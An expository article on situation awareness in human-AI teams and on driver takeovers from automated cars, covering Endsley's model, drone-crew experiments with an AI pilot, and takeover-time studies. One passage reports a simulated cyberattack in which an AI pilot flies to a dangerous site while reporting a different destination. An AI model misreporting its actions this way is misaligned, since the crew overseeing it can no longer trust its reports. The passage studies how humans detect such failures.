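# Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams and Handoff Failures in Self-Driving Cars

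## What situation awareness is and what a driver and a car must know about each other

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have applied the idea to pilots, surgeons, soldiers and drivers, who all work in conditions that change quickly and where a late or mistaken reading can cause harm. The engineer Mica Endsley, who developed the most widely used model of the concept, found 47 studies in which people's situation awareness predicted how well they performed, according to the US National Academies' research review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022).

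Situation awareness is more complicated in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey, because the person and the car share the driving and the car must sometimes pass control to the person. This transfer is called a handoff. The driver then needs to know about the car as well as the road, and the car needs to estimate whether the driver is fit to take over.

### Three levels and a way to measure them

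Endsley published her definition of situation awareness in 1988 and built a full model around it in 1995. She defined it as perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space" (level 1), comprehending their meaning (level 2) and projecting their status into the near future (level 3).

A driver in the middle lane of a motorway is coming up to roadworks. She notices cones slanting across the lane to her left and, a little ahead in that lane, a van with its indicator flashing (perception). She understands that the lane is closing and that the van has to leave it (comprehension). She then expects the van to pull in front of her within a few seconds and judges that the gap will be too small at her present speed (projection), so she eases off the accelerator before the van moves over. A driver who saw the same van but assumed that someone had left the indicator on by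 mistake would have perceived the situation without understanding it. The levels need not come in strict order. Someone who has read a sign about roadworks, for example, already expects cones and looks for them.

The best-known test of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and questions the participant about the situation at that moment. In the roadworks case, the questions might be which lane the van is in, why it has to move and where it will be in five seconds. The simulator records the true situation, so the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong. *Multiteam Systems Handling Time-Sensitive Targets*, a study of military teams, adapted the method. Its level 1 questions covered facts such as the team's available resources, level 2 questions covered the actions open to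 the team, and level 3 questions covered what the enemy would probably do.

In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and found 38 tools, which they sorted into self-ratings, observer ratings, probing questions and physiological measures. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, and they recommend it as current best practice, though the reviews also raised concerns about its usability. Its freeze interrupts the task under study and is impossible on a real motorway. Asking people afterwards to rate their own awareness avoids the interruption, but a driver who never noticed the van does not know that she missed anything. Eye tracking runs continuously but mostly captures level 1. It can show that a driver's eyes were pointed at the van, but not whether she understood what the van was about to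 do. The cameras that some cars use to monitor their drivers have the same limitation.

### Awareness in a team

Endsley judges a team's awareness by whether each member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. If a passenger sees a van and the driver does not, the team has a gap, because the driver is the one who must respond to the van. Shared awareness is narrower. It is the degree to which members agree about the things that two or more of them need to know. A driver and a passenger reading the map do not both need to know the whole route, but they should agree on which exit comes next.

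Researchers do not always measure the two separately. The military study just mentioned computed a team's shared awareness as the average of its members' individual scores. Two people who each answered a different half of the questions correctly would score 50 per cent on that measure, even though they disagreed on every question.

When a team includes a machine, its members have more to be aware of. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, divides this awareness into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. Taskwork awareness covers the job itself, which here means the road and the traffic. Agent awareness covers those doing the job, including what the car's sensors can detect in this weather and how tired the driver is. Teamwork awareness covers how they divide the work, such as who is steering and who is supposed to brake for the van. In older machines that division was fixed, and people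 could learn it once in training. The National Academies committee points out that when tasks move back and forth between person and machine, both have to keep this knowledge up to date. The committee also sees ample room for mismatch, because people and AI systems gather information through different sensors and interpret it with different models. A car may measure the van's distance far more exactly than the driver can, but have nothing in its software that links a row of cones to a van changing lanes.

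In most earlier models, only the human has awareness, and the machine is one more thing to be aware of. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, give the machine its own awareness. They start from an older idea, the perceptual cycle, in which a mental model of the situation directs what someone looks for and does, and new information from the world then revises the model. In their framework, the human and the AI each have such a cycle, and the team has a third, which consists of a common understanding of the task and of each other, a division of control, and the world on which both parties act. The "transactive part", meaning whatever each party passes on to the other, connects the individual cycles to the team's.

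For a car, this means that the machine's picture of the road can be wrong or out of date independently of the driver's, and that the machine needs information about the driver. Gao and colleagues argue that when people act as a backup for an AI system, behavioural and physiological signs of their condition become vital to it. However, the framework is a theoretical proposal, and parts of it would be hard to test. Its claim that a team will perform well as long as its understanding and control hold up, whatever else goes wrong, comes close to being true by definition.

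Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, argue that autonomous systems cannot share awareness with people, in part because they cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise. By shared awareness they mean something close to two minds understanding a situation in the same way. A handoff requires less. For a driver and a car, shared awareness can mean that both hold correct and compatible pictures of the road and of each other, as far as each one's task needs. There is evidence that this more modest kind of awareness matters. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review from May 2026, concludes that human-AI teams function better when their interaction strengthens shared awareness and when they use the differences between people and machines instead of imitating an all-human team.

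### Four questions about a driver and a car

Any handoff raises four questions, which are whether the driver knows the state of the road and of the car, and whether the car knows the state of the road and of the driver. A car "knows" something only in the sense that its software holds an accurate, current representation it can act on. The National Academies committee likewise uses the term "AI self-awareness" to mean a system's ability to track its own performance, without implying consciousness.

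If the car in the roadworks example steers and brakes while the driver supervises, the team can fail in any of four ways when the van is about to pull out.

- Does the car know the road? The software tracks the van but makes nothing of the cones, so it predicts that the van will stay in its lane and holds its speed.
- Does the driver know the road? She is reading a message and has seen neither the cones nor the van.
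- Does the car know the driver's state and intent? She has one hand on the wheel and her eyes on her lap. The car registers the hand, classes her as attentive and gives no warning. Or she is fully alert and steers right to make room, and the car treats her steering as an accidental drift and corrects it.
- Does the driver know the car's state and intent? She sees the van, assumes that the car has seen it too and waits for the car to brake. The car has switched to a mode in which it only steers.

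In the last case, the driver's view of the road is perfect, and the car's may be too. They can still hit the van because the driver is relying on the car to brake, and it will not.

### Why supervisors lose track

The classic argument against relying on a driver to watch the road at all times comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

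Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only monitored for long enough may have become a novice again. Yet operators tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

A person taking over also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Anyone who has to act at once has only minimal information to go on. A driver who has to take over from the car at motorway speed has only seconds to build that picture.

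Watching is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The finding does not transfer directly to driving, since a road offers more to look at than a dial that never moves. But the supervising driver has to catch a failure of the car, which may not happen for months on a good system. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She also said that if engineers install a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, they give the person an impossible task, because the person cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them.

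Her remedies depended on the time available. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she thought the system should stop itself. Where a process can be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and if engineers could not provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. A car does not fit neatly into any of these cases. It can stop, unlike an aircraft, but a stationary car in a live motorway lane is a hazard.

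Researchers now describe a person as "out of the loop" when they have stopped following a task that a machine performs and are therefore slow to notice or correct a failure. The National Academies committee attributes the problem to lapses in monitoring, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the machine, and the lower engagement of people who have less to do. As a result, the more a system does and the more reliably it does it, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know to take over, which Endsley calls the automation conundrum. Better automation may still reduce total harm by making failures very rare, even though people handle each failure worse. Human-factors researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

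Giving the person somewhat more of the work helps, but it generally did not solve the problem in the studies the committee reviewed. Another remedy is transparency: showing the person what the machine has detected, what it is set to do next and how certain its assessments are, while there is still time to act. Such a display can help only once the driver looks at it.

### Who must watch and who must act

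The car industry classifies automated driving on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). Handoffs mainly concern Levels 2 to 4, which differ in who has to watch the road and who has to act when the system fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | What the car does | Who must watch the road | Who must act when the system cannot continue |
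|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver, at all times | The driver, at once, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | The car; the driver may look away | The driver, after a takeover request |
| 4, driverless operation | Does all the driving within set limits | The car | The car, by reaching safety on its own |

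A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must take control. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) used an older US government version of the scale with blunter wording. At Level 2 the human "must Monitor & Intervene", and at Level 3 the car is "Fully Autonomous Some of the Time".

Level 2 looks like the watching job that Bainbridge argued people do badly. At Level 3, the driver doesn't have to watch the road but must take over quickly when asked, and may not know the current traffic situation. At Level 4, safety no longer depends on a handoff. These levels assign duties that drivers may not carry out. A driver who reads messages in a Level 2 car is still the only one responsible for watching the road, even though she isn't doing so.

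### Whether the concept explains anything

Some human factors researchers do not accept that situation awareness is a real thing that people have or lose. One critic, whom Moens and colleagues quote, dismissed it as "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) make the fullest case in *Human factors and folk models*. Their worked example is complacency, the tendency to trust automation too much, but both critics and defenders have applied the argument to situation awareness. Such concepts, they argue, replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that someone could measure. They also argue that people stretch these concepts to situations they were never meant for, and that the concepts are hard to falsify. After a crash, for example, someone might say that the driver hit a van because she had lost situation awareness,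 when the only evidence that she had lost it is that she hit the van. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people observably do than infer uncertain states of mind.

Dekker later added the moral objection that investigators and courts had begun to accuse people of "losing situation awareness", as though this were a lapse on their part, and that researchers had helped make the accusation possible. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's argument to their own discipline. They contend that its standard remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can enlarge the problems they are meant to solve.

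Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept in 2008, citing a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can define situation awareness by how they measure it, and can distinguish it from attention, memory, workload, decision-making and performance. They have the better case on circularity, at least in the laboratory, because SAGAT scores a driver's awareness before anyone knows how the drive will end. The score may not match the outcome, so the claim that awareness affects performance could turn out false. After a real crash, investigators have no frozen simulation and must work backwards from video, vehicle logs and testimony, so Dekker and Hollnagel's warning still applies. Investigators can explain a crash by "lost situation awareness" only if they can identify which information the driver lacked and why.

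Unlike both camps, Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and devices and arises from the exchanges among them. Gao and colleagues explain that, in this view, the members of a system have different goals, so they need compatible pictures of the situation rather than identical ones. They also need to pass each other the right information in a form the receiver can use. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a direct answer to Dekker, concedes that his criticism would be right if situation awareness were a matter of one faulty human component, but argues that the system is what loses awareness. Endsley rejects this view, arguing that data in a display or a computer is not awareness.

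The disagreement changes what counts as the cause of a crash. Suppose the car's radar detects the van but nothing on the dashboard alerts the driver. In an account centred on the individual, the cause is the driver's failure to notice the van, while in the distributed account it is the car's failure to pass on the detection, which an engineer can fix. The weakness of the systems view is measurement. Moens and colleagues found one review that dealt with the awareness of whole systems, and the tools it listed, a self-rating questionnaire and indirect measures such as eye tracking, measure individual people.

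## An AI pilot in a three-person drone crew

One way to measure a team's awareness is to disrupt its work and see whether the members can fix the problem together. Nancy Cooke, a human factors researcher in Arizona, and her colleagues have used this method with crews who fly a simulated drone. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes crews in which a computer program was the pilot and worked with two people. These crews have the same basic problem as a self-driving car and its driver, in that one member has information that another needs and must pass it on in time.

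### The crew and its task

A mission lasted up to 40 minutes, during which the crew usually had to photograph 11 or 12 targets. The navigator planned the route and knew the details of each waypoint, including any speed and altitude limits. The pilot controlled the aircraft's heading, altitude and speed. The photographer set the camera and knew what altitude and speed each picture required. They had to coordinate each photograph by typed message. The navigator told the pilot about the next waypoint, the pilot and photographer agreed on altitude and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good so that the pilot could fly on.

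The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot on ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition that simulates processes such as memory retrieval. The pilot had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it was poor at interpreting written messages. The experimenters therefore gave the navigator and photographer templates that put everything about a waypoint in one message, written in complete sentences. They explained in the instructions that if the photographer asked for more altitude while the navigator was halfway through describing the next waypoint, the pilot might apply the request to the wrong place. The pilot would probably also fail to recognize "haere" as a misspelling of a waypoint called H-area.

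Thirty crews, ten of each of three types, flew five missions each. In the first type, two volunteers worked with the software pilot. In the second, all three members were volunteers. In the third, an experimenter flew the aircraft expertly and followed a script for requesting and sending information at the right moments.

During the missions, the experimenters introduced "roadblocks", such as an unplanned new target. To get past one, whoever learned of the change had to tell whoever needed to act on it. The experimenters measured team awareness by whether the crew succeeded. Unlike SAGAT, which questions individuals, this method detects failures to pass information on. However, it can't distinguish a crew that never noticed a new target from one that noticed it and ran out of time. It is also close to a measure of performance, so the awareness and performance results were unlikely to differ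 much.

### How the crews did

Cooke and colleagues found that the expert's crews did best on every main measure, but the comparison between the software and the novice pilots was less clear.

| Average result | Software pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target processing score (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
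| Pilot's individual score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The mission score combined missed targets, the rate of good photographs and time spent with warnings or alarms showing. The software crews' lead over the novices on this score could easily be due to chance. In the journal account of the experiment, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) concluded that the software crews performed "as well" as the all-human ones. This slightly overstates the result, because ten crews of each type are too few to show that two groups are equal.

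Target processing was significantly worse with the software pilot. A crew lost one point for every second it spent inside a target area and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph. The 46-point gap between the software and novice crews equals 46 extra seconds at every target, or one more failed photograph for roughly every four targets.

The AI pilot's own score averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, which was better than the human novices did. With people, it averaged 608. Technical faults explain some of the drop, because in four missions the program stopped responding to its crew altogether, even when their messages were clear and timely. But the researchers had predicted that it would do better alone than in a team, and the poor coordination in its crews fits that prediction.

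On team awareness, the expert crews' odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times those of the novice crews and about seven times those of the software crews. The difference between the software and novice crews was not statistically significant. However, a scoping review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, reports that human-machine teams score significantly lower than all-human teams on coordinated awareness. These may be different measures, since a crew can solve a problem even if the right people don't tell each other about it promptly.

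### Sending information before anyone asks

In research on teams, "pushing" information means sending it unasked, and "pulling" it means requesting it. In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) found that crews that pushed more information tended to have better team awareness and performance. They described crews with the software pilot as relying more on pulling.

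The counts in the 2016 report only partly support that description. The software crews sent fewer status updates and had to repeat more requests, but they also asked fewer questions about each other's status than the all-human crews did. Between the first mission and the last, the novice crews' questions fell from 14.2 to 7.4, which suggests that members were learning to supply information before anyone asked for it. The software crews' questions barely changed, going from 5.5 to 5.8.

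Suppose the aircraft is approaching a target that the photographer can only capture from above 3,000 feet. A good pilot reports the altitude as the aircraft levels off. To do that, the pilot has to know what the photographer is about to do, what information that step requires and when it would arrive too late to be useful. A pilot without this knowledge has no reason to send the altitude, so the photographer has to notice that it is missing, type a question and wait. In an earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues with 20 all-human crews, the half that used text took 10.5 seconds on average to open a message. A question and its answer would involve two such delays, plus the typing.

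Demir and colleagues concluded much the same about the software pilot. It could communicate and identify its own needs, but it did not identify its teammates' needs in time, especially when something unexpected happened.

The AI pilot lacked what is usually called a shared mental model. According to the review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), people have one when they understand their task and each other's part in it similarly enough to predict each other's needs and behaviour. A mental model is lasting knowledge, such as knowing that photographers need to know the altitude, whereas situation awareness concerns the present, such as knowing that this photographer needs it now. The review also found that researchers lack an effective way to measure shared mental models in human-AI teams.

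In Cooke's own theory, a team's communication is its thinking, and interaction predicts results better than shared knowledge does. One of the all-human experiments offers some support. Crews improved over five missions, yet their members' understanding of how task concepts such as altitude and zoom relate to each other became neither more alike nor more accurate. But that test covered knowledge of the task, and data collection problems prevented the researchers from reporting what members knew about one another's roles. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that crews improved because members got better at predicting each other's needs.

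The expert crews show how much one member can influence the others, an effect Demir and colleagues call entrainment. Only their mission scores improved with practice, while the software crews' scores fell from the first mission to the last. Demir and colleagues also measured how regularly patterns of messages recurred and found the software crews too rigid, the novice crews too erratic, and the expert crews in between. But the expert was also better at flying, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from communication alone.

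### When the pilot fails or misreports

In a later experiment, the researchers replaced the software with a trained experimenter who imitated it, so that they could schedule the pilot's failures. Demir and colleagues describe 20 crews, each with two volunteers, that flew ten missions over two sessions. In some failures, a crew member's display lost information. In others, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed, for example by flying on before the photographer had finished. In the final mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly to a site known to be dangerous while claiming to be going elsewhere.

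Crews overcame more of the display failures as the missions went on, but fewer of the pilot's failures, and they handled the cyberattack badly. The difference between display and pilot failures makes sense because someone whose screen goes blank knows what is missing and can ask a colleague for it. When a pilot confidently reports the wrong destination, crew members have no obvious reason to check the report against another source.

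McNeese, Demir and colleagues found in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that trust was related to team performance in a similar simulation. Distrust of the AI pilot may make crews work badly, or the pilot's repeated failures may cause the distrust.

### What language models change

A current language model would understand "haere", and crews would not need templates to talk to it. The software pilot's other handicap was not knowing what to send, to whom and when, and fluency alone doesn't fix that.

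Most work with language models has not tested whether an AI can offer teammates information at the right time. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, and found that individuals with an AI assistant matched two-person teams without one. The assistant only responded to prompts, and nothing depended on it volunteering information at a particular moment. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) lists anticipating human actions as a requirement for a machine teammate, but its results so far come from 35 people who worked without AI support, as a baseline for later tests.

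But a machine member does not always hold a team back. McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) found in *Who/What is My Teammate?* that mixed human-AI teams outscored all-human teams in a simulated emergency response task, and that all-AI teams did best. The drone results are therefore evidence about one pilot in a task that depends heavily on timing, not about machines in teams generally.

### Whether a machine is a teammate

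Cooke and colleagues call their AI pilot a teammate to distinguish it from a machine that a person only supervises. The pilot had its own role, and the other two crew members could not do their jobs without it. On this view, a team is any group of people and machines that depend on each other and coordinate to complete a task, so a driver and a partly automated car would qualify.

Critics think the word implies more than that. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007) that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people expect of team members. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), would rather have designers build powerful tools that stay under human control, partly because people have to remain responsible.

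The best argument for calling an AI a "teammate" is that the word makes engineers think about coordination. Demir and colleagues want developers to train agents in the principles of teamwork, including the roles and needs of the other members. A teammate's most important skill is understanding the others' tasks, yet they concede that their own AI pilot understood very little about anyone else's.

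Telling people that a teammate is software can also affect how they behave. In another of the experiments, a human volunteer flew the aircraft in all 20 crews, but the experimenters told half of the crews that the pilot was software. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reported an early observation that these crews seemed to ignore the pilot and write to it tersely. The full data did not support this, since both groups sent similar numbers of messages and had nearly identical mission scores. But the crews told that the pilot was software planned less and processed targets less efficiently, even though the pilot could use ordinary language. They also liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload by the last mission. Later, 90 per cent of them said they had suspected the pilot was human, although the question was leading.

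The word "teammate" is useful for engineers if it reminds them that the machine needs a model of the person. It is riskier for drivers, because a human passenger who saw a van about to pull out would probably shout a warning, and a driver who thinks of the car as a teammate may expect it to do the same.

### From a drone crew to a car

None of these experiments involved driving. Crews exchanged about a hundred messages in a 40-minute mission, whereas a driver may supervise a car for weeks before it sends an important one. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 320 metres in the 10.5 seconds that crew members took to open a text, so there is little time for a question and an answer. Drivers would notice a chime or a spoken warning much sooner, so the 10.5-second figure doesn't predict how they would respond.

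Sending information without being asked is therefore more important in a car than in the drone. In the roadworks example, the car's map might show the lane closure two kilometres ahead. Software that models only its own task would not alert the driver until it reached a situation it couldn't handle, because it doesn't need her before then. If it also modelled her task, it would tell her about the closure now, because she needs time to look up, find the van and work out what it will do.

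In the experiment on beliefs about the pilot, crews that sent more messages tended to score somewhat lower, and a driver who hears constant warnings may stop listening. Designers also can't count on practice to improve coordination as it did in the expert crews, because those crews trained beforehand and then worked together for hours, while a driver may rarely have to take over.

The navigator and photographer also had work to do throughout, so someone could be expected to read the AI pilot's messages. A driver may miss a car's messages when the car has been doing most of the driving, so what information it should give her, and how early, depends on what she is doing at the time.

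## Experiments on taking back control from an automated car

Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how long a driver needs to take over from an automated car. In a typical one, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or watches a video while the car drives itself. She then gets a chime and a message to take over because a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane. The researchers measure her takeover time, which runs from this takeover request to her first deliberate steering or braking. They compare it with the time budget, which runs from the request to when the car would reach the obstacle if it kept its lane and speed.

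According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, researchers generally count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10 per cent, so resting a hand on the wheel does not count.

### The steps of a handoff

Suppose the driver in the roadworks example is reading a message in a Level 3 car when the car issues a takeover request because of the lane closure. She has to notice the alert, look up, and put her hands on the wheel. Then she has to make sense of the roadworks and predict what the van will do. She chooses between braking and changing lanes, acts, and brings the car back to a steady course. Some of these steps overlap, and their order varies between drivers.

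The most cited timings come from a simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues (2013). *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) gives the experiment's average times for the early steps. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports times for similar steps in a real car on a Swedish test track. Each range in the table covers the averages for two different time budgets.

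| Step after the request | Simulator | Test track |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 s | – |
| First look at the dashboard message | – | 0.8 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road ahead | – | 2.9–3.4 s |
| Look in the mirrors | about 3 s | – |
| First deliberate steering or braking | 2.1–2.9 s | – |
| Driver switches the automation off | – | 4.4–5.0 s |
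| Eyes settle on the road until the obstacle | – | 5.7–9.3 s |

The test-track drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds to switch the automation off, whereas in most simulator studies any steering or braking switches it off. This explains part of the difference between the columns. Neither column lists a time for understanding the scene, because cameras and pedal sensors can't record when a driver understands it.

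### Five seconds or seven

Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds to take over before the car, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour, would hit a stationary obstacle. Drivers given 5 seconds took over after 2.1 seconds on average, which left them about 2.9 seconds to avoid the obstacle. Those given 7 seconds took longer to take over, 2.9 seconds on average, but still had about 4.1 seconds left.

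The drivers with less time braked and steered more abruptly. Both groups did worse than people who had driven manually throughout. According to Pipkorn and colleagues' summary, the drivers taking over from automation steered later, strayed out of their lane or produced accelerations two to three times as high as the manual drivers did. Gold and colleagues judged that drivers had low situation awareness even with 7 seconds. Later experimenters nevertheless used 7 seconds more often than any other time budget.

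Drivers in other experiments also took longer to take over when they had more time. A review by McDonald and colleagues (2019) found that takeover time increased by 0.27 seconds for each extra second of budget. In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, the average takeover time rose from 2.1 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.0 with 7 seconds and 3.5 with 11, then fell to 3.1 with 15. Average takeover time is therefore a poor measure of how long drivers need, since it partly depends on how long the experimenter gave them. A driver who takes over a second later may have used that second to check the mirrors.

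### Designing for the slowest drivers

The largest collection of takeover times is a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019), which covered 520 cases from 129 studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. One of the main reasons for the differences was urgency, as drivers took over faster when a collision was close. Drivers also became faster with practice.

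Most experiments use urgent situations, but many real handoffs will not be urgent, such as one that a car plans well before its motorway exit. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) therefore had drivers take over without time pressure. The drivers took considerably longer than earlier studies had reported, and those who were busy with another task were slower and varied more. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) cites their work and the meta-analysis for a range of 0.7 to 23.8 seconds. The long times don't prove that drivers need 20 seconds, because a driver who sees no danger may finish what she is doing first. But she has to look up before she can judge whether there is danger, so a car can't assume that she will respond quickly when there is.

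Takeover times are also skewed, with most drivers near the fast end and a few taking far longer. In one experiment that gave drivers 10 seconds to take over, the median was 3.5 seconds and the slowest driver took 6.7. A time limit based on the average would leave that driver no time to steer. If a manufacturer's cars made 100,000 handoffs a day and 1 per cent of drivers needed longer than the time allowed, 1,000 handoffs a day would give the driver too little time.

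Some drivers on the test track were slow for mundane reasons. Two pressed the buttons too briefly or missed them and had to try again. A third was using a phone and a notebook with both feet up on the seat, so she had to move her legs and put her things away before she could drive. An earlier request, or a car that could detect how she was sitting and allow for it, would have helped her more than a faster reaction.

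Takeover times in real cars can be much shorter. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, according to figures that Liang and colleagues took from Favarò and colleagues (2019). The drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly someone reading a magazine would take over.

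### Taking control before understanding the road

A driver can grip the wheel and switch off the automation without knowing what is around her. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) showed this on public roads around Gothenburg in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*. Thirty Volvo employees rode in a car that seemed to drive itself while a driver in the back seat steered it with hidden controls (a "Wizard of Oz" study). Each participant received four takeover requests, and the researchers coded, ten times a second, where the participant was looking.

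The share of gazes on the road ahead fell from 37 per cent at the moment of the request to take back control to 8 per cent one second later. The request drew the drivers' eyes to the dashboard, which showed a message that the autopilot was ending and a red bar counting down the 6 seconds they had to respond. Drivers looked at the dashboard at least twice after three-quarters of the requests. Attention to the road did not return to the level of ordinary driving, a little over 70 per cent, until about 15 seconds after the request.

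*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, reports on takeovers from the same public-road experiment. Every participant switched off the automation within 10 seconds, so by that measure every handoff succeeded. But drivers were in control for several seconds before they were looking at the road as much as drivers normally do.

Drivers who look back at the road need time to work out what is on it. In one of Lu's experiments, 34 people each watched 24 animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road seen from the driver's seat. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked how fast each was going relative to their own. Their accuracy about the number and position of the cars improved with longer clips and levelled off at between 7 and 12 seconds, but their accuracy about speeds was still improving at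 20 seconds.

In Endsley's three levels, knowing where the cars are is perception, but a driver also needs their relative speeds to project where they will be. A driver who has watched for 7 seconds may know there is a van ahead on the left and still misjudge whether she will pass it before it moves over. However, Lu's test requires more than most handoffs do, because people had to rebuild a whole scene from memory, whereas the driver at the roadworks mainly needs to know about the van and whatever is behind her.

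In a second experiment, Lu added a decision by showing 32 people similar clips and asking them whether to brake, steer left, steer right or leave the automation in control. Some clips ended with the car in front slowing to a standstill. People who watched for 9 seconds chose correctly in 75 per cent of the dangerous scenes. When they had only 1 second, the stopping car held their attention so strongly that they did not check the rear-view mirror. Drivers who swerve immediately after a takeover request may likewise have seen the obstacle but not the car in the next lane.

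Steering also remains unsteady for a while after drivers take back control. Lu cites simulator studies by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) and by Desmond and colleagues (1998) as evidence that drivers may need up to 20 or 40 seconds to stabilise the car fully. One explanation, given in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, is that people's hands continually follow their eyes when they steer, and automation breaks that link because where the driver looks no longer affects where the car goes. The driver then has to re-establish the link while the car is moving.

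Merat and colleagues also found that drivers looked at the road less around a takeover when it was triggered by their looking away than when it came at fixed intervals. One group had to take over every six minutes, and the other whenever they had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. Around the time of the takeover, the first group directed about 70 per cent of their gaze at the road and the second group 58 per cent. The second group reached 80 per cent after 15 to 20 seconds.

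### Awareness and spare capacity

A good takeover depends on more than the driver's awareness. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) compared awareness with spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can do and what the task demands. An experienced driver has plenty of spare capacity on an empty road but less in dense traffic.

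In one study, 57 drivers each completed nine simulated takeovers, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a memory game. In the hardest version, drivers had to press a button whenever a blue box appeared in the same place as two steps earlier. The request to take over always came 7 seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead on a motorway with a 100 km/h limit. Drivers rated their awareness, capacity and performance after each takeover, and glasses recorded their eye movements throughout. The researchers then trained a statistical model on 466 takeovers to find which measurements improved its predictions.

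Drivers with higher situation awareness responded faster, especially in their first reflexive movements. Spare mental capacity had more influence on the quality of the takeover, which included the drivers' own ratings and the car's path. This would explain why a driver can react promptly and still drive badly for the next few seconds, since she may have understood the situation but had too much to do at once.

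The awareness scores came partly from ratings that drivers gave after the takeover, so a driver who had just avoided the crash neatly may have inferred that she had been aware. The capacity scores have the same problem. The eye-tracking data reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Freezing the simulation at the takeover request and questioning drivers then, as SAGAT does, would have avoided it.

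### Adapting the request to the driver

Since drivers and situations vary so much, many researchers want the car to choose the time budget for each handoff. Liang and colleagues propose a simple sum in their review:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer includes the time the driver needs to steer round the obstacle and a margin for errors in the prediction. The averages calculated from ten published experiments are 2.65 seconds for the takeover time and 6 seconds for the buffer. The total is about 8.7 seconds, a little less than the ten seconds in UN rules for Level 3 cars.

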